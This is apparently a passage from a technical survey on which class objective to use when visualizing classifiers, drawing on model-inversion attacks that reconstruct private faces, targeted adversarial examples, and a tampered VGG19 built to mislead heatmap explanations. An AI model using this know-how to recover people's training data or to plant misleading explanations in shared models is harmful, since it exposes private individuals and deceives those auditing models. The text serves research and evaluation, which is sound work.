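*Plug & Play* also contains a rough comparison of targets, although Nguyen and colleagues don't present it as one. DGN-AM, an earlier method from the same group, searched for a generator input whose image maximizes the class's logit. They reran it with the gradient of log p_c as the class term and report that they reproduced the original results, including the main defect, that runs from different random starts end at nearly the same picture. So with that generator the logit and the log-probability seem to have given similar images, at least by eye,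 though the rerun also differed slightly in its other settings and there was no quantitative comparison. But when they used log p_c with a learned prior that acts directly on the pixels, the samples resembled real images poorly. Their results depended a good deal on the choice of prior and perhaps very little on the choice of target.

A proper test would be fairly simple. It would use the same classifier, starting images and prior for the logit and for log p_c, rescale the class gradient to a fixed length before adding the prior's gradient, and tune the prior's strength separately for each target. If the log-probability images still looked worse, the cause would be the gradient's direction. The class-visualization papers discussed so far don't describe such a test when they justify their choice of target. The closest measurements come from two related tasks in which researchers also optimize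 an input for a class but can score the result numerically.

### Replacing cross-entropy with the logit in face reconstruction

Privacy researchers use model inversion to test how much of a model's training data can be recovered from it. They take a network that recognizes particular people and try to reconstruct a recognizable face for one of them. The usual procedure closely resembles class visualization with a strong prior. A generator trained on public photographs of other people produces the faces, and an optimizer adjusts the generator's input until the recognition network assigns the image to the chosen person. Until about 2022, the standard objective was cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of that person.

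Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a second classifier assigns to the intended person. This classifier has learned the same people but has a different architecture or random start. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024) treat attack accuracy as the primary measure in *MIBench*, a benchmark of twelve attack methods and seven defences, because they reason that a reconstruction another network also recognizes must expose more of the private data. They built the benchmark partly because each new method had been tested mainly at the image resolution that suited it, which makes accuracy figures hard to compare across papers and safer to compare within one.

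Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, are a different group from the one behind *Plug & Play*. They revived the suppression argument, but stated it in terms of the features h that feed the last layer. Cross-entropy is satisfied when h separates "Simon" from "Peter" and "David", and h can do that either by moving toward Simon's weight vector or by moving away from everyone else's. A reconstruction needs the features to be close to those of Simon's real photographs, and lowering the other scores does not guarantee this. They therefore replaced cross-entropy with the negative logit plus a penalty,

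−w_c · h + λ‖h − h_ref‖²

where h_ref is a reference feature vector estimated from public faces. They kept the same generators and recognition networks and changed only the objective. GMI and KEDMI in the table are two existing reconstruction methods. KEDMI is the stronger one, because its generator also learns from the recognition network during training. All the faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

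| Recognition network | Method | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Accuracy with logit and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | KEDMI | 80.53% | 92.47% |
| IR152 | GMI | 30.60% | 78.53% |
| face.evoLve | KEDMI | 81.40% | 92.53% |
| face.evoLve | GMI | 27.07% | 61.67% |
| VGG16 | KEDMI | 74.00% | 89.07% |
| VGG16 | GMI | 19.07% | 69.67% |

The change helped in every case. It also helped when the public faces used to train the generator came from a different collection, where GMI on IR152 rose from 17.20% to 56.00%. A third method, VMI, gained less, from 59.96% to 68.34%.

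On IR152, the new objective removed about 69 percent of GMI's failures and about 61 percent of KEDMI's, which is not a large difference. GMI gained about 48 points and KEDMI only 12, but KEDMI had far less room to improve, so the gap in points is not good evidence that the target matters most when the prior is weak.

The penalty makes these results hard to use in the argument about class visualization. Nguyen and colleagues added it because an optimizer can otherwise raise the logit crudely by making the whole feature vector longer. Completing the square shows how much it changes the objective. Up to a constant, the loss equals

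λ‖h − (h_ref + w_c / 2λ)‖²

so the optimizer is trying to reach one fixed point in feature space, a typical face shifted some distance along the person's weight vector. With a plain logit target there is no such point, and the score can grow without limit. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the features a sensible destination rather than from ignoring the other classes. The accuracy figures in the table can't separate the two.

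Nguyen and colleagues also plotted the features for three randomly chosen people. With cross-entropy, the KEDMI reconstructions of two of them were visibly separate from the features of their real photographs. With the new loss, the reconstructions were closer for all three. This fits their argument that high confidence doesn't guarantee typical features, but it would fit equally well if the cross-entropy run had stalled for lack of gradient before it reached the person's region of feature space.

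### Losses that keep their gradient and still lower rivals

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) also replaced cross-entropy in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, but their reason was that its gradient fades as p_c quickly approaches 1 during reconstruction. They used the max-margin loss instead, which is the largest rival logit minus the target's logit. Its derivatives are always −1 for the target and +1 for the strongest rival, so minimizing it pushes that rival down as hard as it pushes the target up.

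They compared the cross-entropy, max-margin and Poincaré losses on a VGG16 recognition network, averaging results over 100 people. Another group had introduced the Poincaré loss a year earlier to fix the same fading gradient. This loss rescales the logits so that their absolute values add up to 1, then computes their distance from an ideal answer with 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere. The distance is measured in a curved space where lengths stretch toward the edge.

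- With cross-entropy, the gradient and the loss both fell quickly to about zero, and the target's logit levelled off in the later iterations.
- With the Poincaré loss, the gradient shrank less, the loss hardly changed, and the target's logit also levelled off. (Doubling every logit leaves this loss unchanged, which may be why.)
- With max-margin, the gradient stayed the steadiest of the three, and the target's logit kept rising to the highest value.

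Max-margin also gave the best accuracy, most clearly when the public faces differed a lot from the private ones.

If suppressing competing classes were the main problem with cross-entropy, a loss that pushes the strongest rival down at full strength throughout the run should have had the same problem, but it did better. Yuan and colleagues even count the contrast with other classes as an advantage, because it helps to distinguish the person from everyone else, whereas Nguyen and colleagues wanted the optimizer to pay less attention to the other classes. Both replacements beat cross-entropy, and in both, the gradient with respect to the logits does not vanish as the network becomes certain.

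Yuan and colleagues used Adam, whose rescaling only partly makes up for a fading gradient. With their settings, Adam's running average of squared gradients reaches back about 1,000 steps, which is longer than their 600-step runs. Large gradients from early in a run therefore keep the divisor large, and later steps shrink roughly along with the gradient. This means the tiny gradient at high probability could still hurt a run that uses Adam, even if the tiny gradient at low probability could not, since Adam's rescaling works well when the gradient starts small and grows.

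There are three reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The max-margin loss pushes down only one competing logit at a time, while a probability target pushes down all of them in proportion to their probabilities. Yuan and colleagues' standard method also trains the generator with the max-margin loss, so if they used one generator for all three losses, it may have favoured the max-margin loss. Finally, a generator that can produce only faces is unlikely to produce the strange images that suppression might otherwise cause.

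### A return to cross-entropy

If the only problem is that the gradient is too short, a larger step should make up for much of it. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) give some evidence on this in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, although the paper is about privacy defences. They replaced the Poincaré loss in a standard method with cross-entropy at ten times the learning rate, keeping the generator and the recognition networks fixed. They also tried a variant called negative label smoothing. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the target class a weight of 1 and the others 0, while the variant gives the target about 1.05 and spreads −0.05 evenly over all the classes.

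That small change removes the ceiling. When p_c is 0.999, the derivative with respect to the target's logit is 0.001 for ordinary cross-entropy and about 0.051 for the smoothed version. Once the target dominates, minimizing the smoothed loss amounts to maximizing 0.05 times the difference between the target's logit and the average of all the logits. The objective therefore starts as a log-probability and becomes close to a logit, with a slight, equal downward push on every class.

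The table gives attack accuracy for networks trained without any privacy defence. FaceScrub is a second collection of celebrity faces, with 530 people.

| Network and faces | Poincaré loss, standard rate | Cross-entropy, tenfold rate | Smoothed cross-entropy, tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 82.3% | 86.1% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | 45.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub | 89.0% | 82.8% | 97.8% |
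| DenseNet-169, CelebA | 50.3% | 47.4% | 67.4% |

Plain cross-entropy with a large step did about as well as the loss that had replaced it, a little better in one case and a little worse in two. The smoothed version did best in all four comparisons, by 9 to 24 points. This fits the idea that the vanishing gradient near certainty does damage that a larger step only partly repairs.

Smith and colleagues changed the loss and the learning rate together, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. The pattern also didn't hold for a second reconstruction method, which also adjusts the generator's internal features. With that method, the original recipe reached 97.6 percent on ResNet-152 and FaceScrub, compared with 90.8 for the smoothed loss and 78.1 for plain cross-entropy. The tenfold increase in learning rate may have been too large for that method. Smith and colleagues say that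 trying several rates instead of a fixed factor of ten might give further gains.

Testing with a single fixed recipe can be badly misleading, as one of the defended networks shows. Its developers had trained it to be overconfident, which disrupts the gradients that reconstruction depends on. Only 10.5 percent of reconstructions succeeded with the standard recipe, compared with 46.7 percent with cross-entropy and a larger step, and 69.2 percent with the smoothed loss. According to Smith and colleagues, the developers missed the effect because they had tested other losses and other step sizes, but not cross-entropy and a larger step together. The 2013 verdict on probability images was reported without any settings, and it may also have missed a combination that works better.

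### What recognition by a second network measures

All these accuracies depend on the second classifier. Smith and colleagues scored the same saved reconstructions with an ordinary classifier and with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to fool the network, which pushes it to rely on features that people can see. For one adversarially trained recognition network, the ordinary classifier recognized 43.0 percent of the reconstructions and the adversarially trained one recognized 90.1 percent. For the undefended ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, the ordinary classifier recognized more, 82.3 percent against 46.3. Both classifiers were more than 93 percent accurate on real photographs.

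The ranking of the losses changed less than the absolute numbers. For the undefended network on FaceScrub, the adversarially trained classifier gave 46.3 percent for the Poincaré recipe, 57.8 for cross-entropy at the higher rate and 76.4 for the smoothed loss, the same order as before. On CelebA, plain cross-entropy was slightly below the Poincaré loss with this classifier, at 48.3 against 51.8 percent.

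A network can also assign high probability to an image that other networks don't recognize. Nguyen and colleagues passed 1,500 face reconstructions, made with KEDMI using cross-entropy loss, to a second recognition network. For 26.7 percent, the loss was low on the network used for optimization but high on the second one. They call this overfitting to the model. A score from a second network detects such images, so it is a better check than the original network's confidence.

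High accuracy on this check still doesn't mean that someone could look at the image and say which features the network uses, which is the purpose of a class visualization. Networks trained on the same photographs can share predictive patterns that people don't notice. Smith and colleagues point out that a generator may build such patterns into a face that looks nothing like the person it is meant to show.

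Face reconstruction and class visualization also have different purposes. A reconstruction succeeds when it resembles the real person, so anything peculiar to the one network counts as an error. Someone visualizing a class often wants to see those peculiarities. If a classifier has learned to associate dumbbells with the arms that hold them, a useful image includes an arm, and an image of a dumbbell alone would hide the problem. A target whose images other networks recognize best could still be worse at revealing such peculiarities, and face reconstruction can't test this.

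### Targeted adversarial examples

The margin and Poincaré losses used in face reconstruction both came from research on adversarial examples, where the same dispute over objectives had already occurred. The relevant task there is making targeted, transferable examples. Researchers alter a photograph so that a network gives it a chosen wrong label, then check whether networks not used in the optimization give it the same label.

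Cross-entropy was the obvious objective for this task as well. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021), in *On Success and Simplicity*, reported that maximizing the target's logit gave results competitive with much more elaborate methods that train extra models for each target class. They argued that others had missed this mainly by stopping the optimization after too few iterations. Weng and colleagues' logit curves suggest why more iterations help the logit objective more than cross-entropy, because only the logit run kept widening the target's lead.

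Gradient length is a less convincing explanation here than in face reconstruction, because methods for this task usually step by the sign of the gradient, which discards its length. If the logit still does better, the direction of the step must account for at least part of its advantage, and competitor suppression affects that direction. Weng and colleagues' variant with a temperature of 20 also supports this explanation, since it behaved much like the plain logit once the extra push against strong rivals was gone.

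The results on the two tasks partly conflict. The max-margin result on faces suggests that pushing hard against the strongest rival is harmless as long as the gradient stays strong, but the adversarial results suggest that it does some harm even when the step size is constant. Different constraints may explain this. A face generator restricts the search to plausible faces, whereas an adversarial example has no image prior beyond the limit on how far each pixel may change. In this respect, an adversarial example is much closer to a class visualization with a weak prior.

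Logit curves and transfer rates cannot show how a picture built from grey or noise would look to a person. The change to an adversarial photograph is too small to see, so a viewer still sees the original scene even when several networks give it the same new label.

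## What a logit leaves undetermined

A logit target keeps its full gradient throughout a run because it leaves out the other classes. But a classifier's prediction depends on every class, so an image can reach a very high goldfish logit without the network classifying it as a goldfish, and two networks that classify every image identically can have very different goldfish logits.

### Images that excite similar classes as well

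In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two antelopes, the hartebeest and the impala. An image that maximizes the hartebeest logit will probably also have a high impala logit, because the two animals look alike. Nothing prevents the impala logit from ending up higher, and the image may then fail to show what is distinctive about a hartebeest.

This can happen in an invented classifier with 1,000 classes, whose last layer receives three features: horns, tan coat and long face. The weights on them are (3, 3, 1) for hartebeest, (4, 4, −1) for impala and zero for the other 998 classes. The hartebeest logit rises fastest when the features move along the hartebeest weights, which mostly adds horns and tan coat. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the hartebeest logit by 4.36 and the impala logit by 5.28. As optimization of the hartebeest logit continues, the network classifies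 the image as an impala with increasing confidence.

The survey recommends maximizing the softmax probability or its logarithm instead, so that the chosen class ends up with the highest value in the layer. It argues that such images are easier to interpret because they contain only features exclusive to the chosen unit, and that neuroscientists prefer selective stimuli for this reason. This brings the other classes back into the objective, nearly reversing the 2013 advice of Simonyan and colleagues, who left them out to keep the image focused on its class.

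Both positions are reasonable, because the logit shows which features count in favour of "hartebeest", while the probability shows which features lead the network to choose it over the alternatives. In the invented classifier, horns are strong evidence for a hartebeest if the alternative is a teapot, but evidence against it if the alternative is an impala.

### Adding the same function to every logit

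Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, a property called shift invariance. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turn this simple fact into an objection to logit-based explanations. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take a trained classifier with logits z_i(x), and any function g(x) that assigns one number to each image x.
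2. Build a second classifier whose logits are z_i(x) + g(x) for every class i.
3. In the softmax formula, every exponential gains the same factor exp(g(x)), which cancels. The two classifiers therefore have the same probabilities and the same cross-entropy loss on every image.
4. The gradient of log p_c is also the same, because the new term contributes ∇g − Σ_j p_j ∇g, which is zero.
5. The gradient of each logit, however, changes from ∇z_i to ∇z_i + ∇g.

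Since g can be any function, the gradient of a given logit can point in any direction without any prediction changing. For example, if g is the teapot logit minus the goldfish logit, the new goldfish logit equals the old teapot logit. Activation maximization for "goldfish" would then produce the old network's picture of a teapot, even though the new network recognizes goldfish as well as before. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

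Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a network from VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. They summed the activations in the upper left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then made Grad-CAM heatmaps for photographs that included a soccer ball on a marked field and a dog.

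When the class score was the logit, the altered network's heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner whatever the photograph showed. For the photograph of the field, this happened for both "soccer ball" and "maze", although the original network's heatmap for "maze" follows the lines on the grass. When the class score was the probability, the altered network's heatmaps matched the original's. More training wouldn't repair the network, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term and so gives it no gradient. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone could tamper with a model in a public repository in this way and its users would hardly notice.

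They also distinguish this from a "Clever Hans" effect, in which a classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on many of the training photographs of horses. A heatmap that highlights the watermark is then correct, because the watermark influences the prediction. In the altered VGG19, the term added from the corner has no influence on the prediction. They tested only heatmaps, but an image that maximized one of this network's logits would presumably fill the corner with whatever excites that layer most, and someone studying the image could easily mistake this for a spurious cue.

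A classifier's predictions leave its logits undetermined, as Srinivas and Fleuret argue, but the usual way of training restricts them a good deal. The average of all the logits is the average weight vector times the features, plus a constant. As in the two-class case, plain gradient descent leaves that average vector at its random starting value, which is only about a thirtieth as long as one class's starting vector. An L2 penalty on the weights shrinks it further. The average logit should therefore barely change from image to image. This argument isn't exact for optimizers like Adam, which rescale the update to each weight separately.

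### Growth in all the features, and the implied density

A class's logit can also rise because the activations in h grow as a whole. In the first section's example, the logits were 4 for goldfish, 3 for lemon and 1 for sparrow. If we ignore the constants b_c, doubling every feature makes them 8, 6 and 2. The lemon logit doubles, but the lemon probability falls from 26 to 12 percent. Maximizing the lemon logit favors this change.

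In their earlier paper, Lerma and Lucas describe an extreme case in which an internal activation raises every logit at the same rate K, and so has no effect on the probabilities. Two such activations are equally irrelevant to the prediction, but ranking them by the logit's gradient makes the one with the larger K seem more important. Lerma and Lucas add that another training run could produce a network with the same outputs and the opposite ranking.

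Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, give this shared growth an interpretation. They treat the exponential of a logit as an unnormalized joint density, a measure of how likely an image x and a class c are to occur together:

p(x, c) = exp(z_c(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the total over all images and classes equal 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, but it is the same for every image. Adding up the classes gives a density for the image alone:

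p(x) = Σ_j exp(z_j(x)) / Z

The logarithm of this density is the LogSumExp of the logits, minus the constant log Z. Dividing the first density by the second cancels Z and gives back the ordinary softmax probability. Any classifier can therefore also serve as a model of which images are likely, although nobody trained it for that purpose. A rearrangement of the formula for the log-probability shows what a logit consists of:

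z_c = log p_c + LogSumExp of all logits

The table applies this to the goldfish logit in the three-class example.

| Logits for goldfish, lemon, sparrow | Goldfish logit | log p for goldfish | LogSumExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 (start) | 4 | −0.35 | 4.35 |
| 4, 0, −2 (competitors suppressed) | 4 | −0.02 | 4.02 |
| 8, 6, 2 (features doubled) | 8 | −0.13 | 8.13 |

Lowering the competing logits raises the target class's log-probability and lowers the implied log-density by the same amount, so the target logit doesn't change. Doubling the features raises the logit by 4, and about 3.8 of this comes from the implied log-density. Adding g(x) to every logit multiplies the implied density of each image x by exp(g(x)) and leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

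Grathwohl and colleagues used g, which they call an "extra degree of freedom" in the logits, to train one network both to classify images and to model their density. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 92.9 percent of test images correctly, against 95.8 percent for an ordinary network of the same type, and part of this gap came from leaving out batch normalization, a standard training aid. On one common measure of image quality, its samples scored 8.76, about as good as those of dedicated generators (8.59 and 8.91). On another, where lower is better, they scored 38.4, clearly worse than the generators' scores of about 25.

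In a network trained this way, unlike in an ordinary classifier, g is not free, because changing it would change the density part of the loss. Each logit therefore has a definite meaning as a score for how likely the image and class are to occur together.

### Whether the implied density resembles real images

If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the logit z_c is also the gradient of the log-density of images given class c. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the 2013 procedure then climbs to a peak of this density, and that adding random noise at each step would make it draw samples from the density instead. They conclude that images made by maximizing a logit depict a generative model implicit in the classifier, and may be of limited use for studying how the classifier tells classes apart.

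This goes a little too far, since the logit's gradient is the sum of the gradients of log p_c and the LogSumExp. While the class probability is low, the log-probability can still rise a lot during a run. Once the probability is near 1, almost all further growth in the logit has to come from the implied density. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 classes, nearly all of the rise in the target's logit from 11.4 to 20 would go into the LogSumExp. Long runs on the logit therefore mostly increase the implied density, and their results depend on how well that density matches real images.

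Srinivas and Fleuret measured this on CIFAR100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. They trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet:

- a baseline trained with cross-entropy only;
- a version with score-matching, an added training term that pulls the gradient of the implied log-density toward that of the real images (it needs only derivatives, so the unknown Z drops out);
- a version with "anti-score-matching", which pushes the implied density away from the real images;
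- a version with a plain penalty on the size of the logit's gradient.

They then started from random inputs, maximized class logits by gradient ascent, and had a separately trained classifier label the results.

| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Logit-maximizing images that the second classifier labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
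| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The anti-score-matched and gradient-penalized networks differ in accuracy by less than two percentage points, but the second classifier recognized 16 percent of the images from the anti-score-matched network and 80 percent of those from the gradient-penalized one. The quality of an image made from a logit clearly depends on something that accuracy hardly reflects. None of the images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks were smoother and less noisy.

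The baseline's implied density was higher for photographs with added noise than for the photographs themselves. The density part of an ordinary classifier's logit may therefore increase with noise, at least near real images. This may be another reason that maximizing a logit requires an image prior.

The experiments support the idea that a better implied density gives better pictures, but they don't isolate the cause. The gradient penalty did better than score-matching, although it has no direct connection to the density of the images. Srinivas and Fleuret were surprised by this and suggest that the penalty somehow leads to density modelling on its own. Since the score-matching term also penalizes large gradients, both methods may have improved the pictures by making the network smoother.

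They conjecture that standard training may unintentionally align the implied density with real images, which would explain why ordinary networks have recognizable structure in their logit gradients. Perhaps this happens because stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, slightly favours small gradients. The baseline's preference for noise suggests that any such alignment is only partial. The nearly constant average logit may be a simpler part of the explanation. If the average barely changes, the gradient of one logit is almost the gradient of its lead over the average class, which does concern discrimination.

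Srinivas and Fleuret advise against tools based on logit gradients, but if people must use them, they recommend networks trained with score-matching or the gradient penalty. Their appendix shows that the gradient of the loss is also unreliable. Adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function to the loss changes its value by at most ε, but can change its gradient by m × ε for each pixel, where m is the speed of the oscillation and can be arbitrarily large. The function g does not affect a target based on probabilities, but some other changes that leave the predictions nearly the same can.

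### The same dispute over heatmaps

Researchers who make heatmaps face the same choice between logits and probabilities. Grad-CAM combines the activation maps of a convolutional layer, weighting each map by the gradient of the class score, averaged over the map. The original method uses the gradient of the logit, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use the probability.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids gradients. It masks the photograph with each activation map and uses the class score of the masked photograph to set the map's weight. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the heatmap for "tiger cat" covered both animals when the method used logits, but only the cat when it used values after a softmax. It's not entirely clear which softmax this was. The text contrasts values before and after the network's softmax, while the pseudocode normalizes logits across the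 activation maps, not across the classes. Normalizing across the maps only gives more weight to maps with high scores, so the example is weak evidence about class probabilities.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives a firmer reason for the difference. He proves that a Grad-CAM heatmap made from the probability of class c is a weighted sum of differences between heatmaps made from logits:

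E_c(post) = p_c Σ_(k≠c) p_k (E_c(pre) − E_k(pre))

Here E_c(pre) is the heatmap from the logit of class c, and E_c(post) is the heatmap from its probability, both before the usual step that sets negative values to zero. The theorem follows from the softmax derivatives given earlier and holds for any heatmap that is linear in the gradient. If the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" both highlight the dog, the subtraction removes at least part of that highlight. The subtraction also removed the corner from the probability heatmaps of the altered VGG19, because the added term contributes equally to the logit heatmap of every class.

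Cai also shows a photograph that ResNet-18 labels an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10^−15. The heatmap made from the logit highlights the animal, but the one made from the probability does not. He attributes this to vanishing gradients. The more precise cause may be rounding, because rescaling a heatmap for display can make up for a tiny gradient but not for one rounded to zero.

He proposes ReST, a score that adds the logit and the log-probability, z_c + log p_c. It behaves well in both of his examples. But because it includes the logit, adding any function g to every logit still changes it, and the altered VGG19 would probably distort its heatmaps too. By the identity above, ReST equals twice the log-probability plus the LogSumExp, so it still includes the implied density but gives it less weight relative to the log-probability than the logit does.

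Lerma and Lucas give more general reasons to favour the probability. They regard logits as an intermediate step in the calculation, because training compares the probabilities with the correct labels. The gradient of the correct class's probability is also enough to calculate an input's entire effect on the loss, whereas calculating it from logits requires the gradients of all of them. They make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, including Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits.

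Testing such claims requires knowing which pixels a network uses. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added a trigger pattern to some training images and gave those images a false label, so that the trigger controlled the network's prediction. A good heatmap for the false label should highlight the trigger. They replaced the highlighted pixels with those of the clean image and checked how often the network still predicted the false label. They also measured how much of the trigger the heatmap had found.

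Across nine methods and three image collections, neither logits nor probabilities were better overall. Grad-CAM and a related method removed the false prediction better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path from a reference image did better with logits. For methods that use the gradient at the input, the better choice varied, but logits helped both these and the path methods locate the trigger. The gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes increased.

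Logit gradients located the trigger better than probability gradients in two of the three families, which suggests that they are less arbitrary in ordinary networks than they can be in principle. However, the benchmark does not test the shared function g, because the only thing planted in these networks was a trigger that changes the prediction. It also uses single gradients, or sums of them, near a given image, while a class visualization follows the gradient for hundreds or thousands of steps.

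Yang and colleagues also tried a contrastive output, which subtracts other classes from the target. For the path methods, it roughly matched the better of the two ordinary choices. Their account of Grad-CAM is inconsistent, because they report a weaker result in the text but call it competitive in the summary of the same experiment.

### Targets that subtract the other classes

Three targets remove the shared function g, because each subtracts from the logit a quantity that also rises by g(x):

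- the centred logit, z_c minus the average of all the logits;
- the margin, z_c minus the largest other logit;
- the log-probability, z_c minus the LogSumExp of all the logits.

These objectives differ in how they treat competing classes. The table compares them with the plain logit, ReST and the log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)). It uses a hypothetical 1,000-class network in which the target class has a probability of 0.2 and its strongest competitor has 0.7.

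| Target | Changes when g is added | Downward push on the strongest rival | Upward push on the class's own logit when p_c is near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Centred logit | no | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Margin | no | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability | no | 0.7 | near 0 |
| ReST | yes | 0.7 | near 1 |
| Log-odds | no | 0.875 | 1 |

Centring the logit repairs the altered VGG19 but does little else. The centred logit pushes all the classes down equally, so an image optimised for hartebeest can still show an impala. In the invented classifier, the best direction for the centred hartebeest logit is almost identical to that for the plain one. Centring also doesn't help when all the features grow. When the features double in the three-class example, the centred lemon logit rises from 0.33 to 0.67 while the lemon probability falls. In an ordinarily trained network, where the average logit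 barely changes, centring should make almost no visible difference. This fits the small-step measurements by Eriksson and colleagues, in which subtracting all the other gradients with equal weight raised the logit but not the accuracy, as the plain logit gradient did. The centred logit is still a sensible default for a network of unknown origin, because it adds negligible computation and keeps the gradient intact.

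Maximising the margin makes the image selective. In the invented classifier, the direction that widens the hartebeest's lead fastest is (0.12, 0.12, 0.98), a long face with only a trace of horns and coat. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the hartebeest logit by 1.72 and leaves the impala and other logits at zero. The network would now classify the image correctly, but the picture would be mostly a face, because horns and coat also raise the impala logit. Maximising the plain logit would give a generic antelope that the network classifies as an impala. Neither picture alone would show everything the classifier has learned about hartebeests, so it makes sense to produce both.

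The margin pushes down only the strongest rival, so when another class overtakes the impala, the push jumps to that class. With many close rivals, the optimization may keep switching between them. The log-odds avoid this because they equal the target logit minus the LogSumExp of the other logits, which is a smooth version of the margin. Each rival is pushed down in proportion to its share of the probability not assigned to the target, and the upward push on the target logit stays at 1 however confident the network becomes. The margin loss worked well in face reconstruction, which suggests that a target of this kind can work well, but those runs relied on a generator that could produce only faces.

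The survey recommends the log-probability as a remedy. In the invented classifier, optimizing it starts almost exactly in the direction of the logit, because all 1,000 classes are equally probable at first and their weights average close to zero. As the impala gains probability, the direction gradually turns toward the hartebeest's long face. The run therefore adds some horns and coat before it concentrates on what separates the two animals, although its gradient shrinks once the hartebeest is nearly certain.

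Choosing log p_c also removes the LogSumExp from the target, and with it the implied density. This may matter little for an ordinary classifier, since the CIFAR100 baseline assigned higher density to noisy photographs than to clean ones. But without that density, only the image prior can favour likely images over unlikely ones.

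## Probability targets combined with a model of natural images

An image prior can be a full probability model, which gives every image x a density p(x) that is high for natural photographs and low for noise. Bayes' rule then determines which class term belongs next to it. The density of images that belong to class c is

p(x | c) = p(c | x) p(x) / p(c)

Here p(c | x) is the softmax probability p_c, and p(c) is how common the class is. Taking logarithms gives a sum:

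log p(x | c) = log p_c + log p(x) − log p(c)

The last term is the same for every image, so its gradient is zero. Gradient ascent on log p_c + log p(x) therefore leads to images that are likely for the class, if both models are right.

Replacing log p_c with the logit adds the LogSumExp of the logits to the sum. This term is, up to a constant, the log density that the classifier implies over images. The optimization then maximizes both this density and the image model's, and in an ordinary classifier the implied density may be high for noise.

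In an invented example, the input is a single number instead of an image, and two equally common classes follow bell curves of unit variance, the target centred on 0 and its rival on 2. At 0, the most likely value for the target class, the gradient of log p_c is −0.24 and the gradient of log p(x) is +0.24, so a search that maximises their sum stays there. With log p_c alone, the search would drift away from the rival without end, to values where neither class has any examples. If a logit that carries the correct implied density replaced log p_c in the sum, the search would settle at about 0.16, closer to the rival, because the sum would count p(x) twice.

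Under Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p_c should fade as the classifier becomes certain. When the classifier is already 99.9 percent certain, more evidence for the class can add only 0.001 to log p_c + log p(x), so the search should depend almost entirely on p(x). Without a good model of p(x), nothing useful guides the search once the gradient fades.

### The three terms of Plug & Play Generative Networks

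In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues turned this sum into a procedure for drawing varied images of a class. They started from Langevin sampling, which climbs the gradient of a log-density while adding random noise, so that it wanders among likely images instead of stopping at one peak. An exact version also rejects some of its moves. They left this out, which does little harm if the steps are small. Their update is

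x_(t+1) = x_t + ε1 ∇log p(x_t) + ε2 ∇log p_c(x_t) + noise with standard deviation ε3

The ε1 term moves the image toward a generic natural image of any class. The ε2 term moves it toward images that the classifier assigns to class c with more confidence. The noise changes the image randomly, so one run can produce several different pictures.

There is no known formula for p(x) for photographs, but the update needs only the gradient of log p(x). A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove added noise, can estimate this gradient. If R(x) is the denoised version of x and σ² is the variance of the noise used in training, then ∇log p(x) is approximately (R(x) − x) / σ². The network's correction, R(x) − x, therefore points toward more likely images.

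The three multipliers also give a common description of earlier methods.

| Method | ε1 (prior) | ε2 (class) | ε3 (noise) | What serves as the image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0 | 1 | 0 | all images equally likely |
| L2 penalty | λ | 1 | 0 | a Gaussian around the average image |
| Blur or jitter | an operation on the image | 1 | 0 | no explicit density |
| DGN-AM, the group's earlier generator method | λ | 1 | 0 | a Gaussian over the generator's input code |
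| Best Plug & Play version | 10^−5 | 1 | 10^−17 | a learned model of the generator's input code |

The older methods add no noise, so they can vary their images only by starting from different points, which gave DGN-AM little variety. The table describes the methods of Simonyan and colleagues and Yosinski and colleagues only approximately, since both used the logit as the class term.

Searching directly over pixels gave blurry images that changed little over hundreds of steps, so Nguyen and colleagues searched over the input code of a generator instead. The code is a list of 4,096 AlexNet activations, from which the generator learned to reconstruct a photograph. Adding a separate denoising network for the codes hardly improved on DGN-AM. The best version, which needed no extra network, passes a code through the generator to get an image, passes the image through AlexNet to get a second code,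 and uses the difference between the two codes as the prior term.

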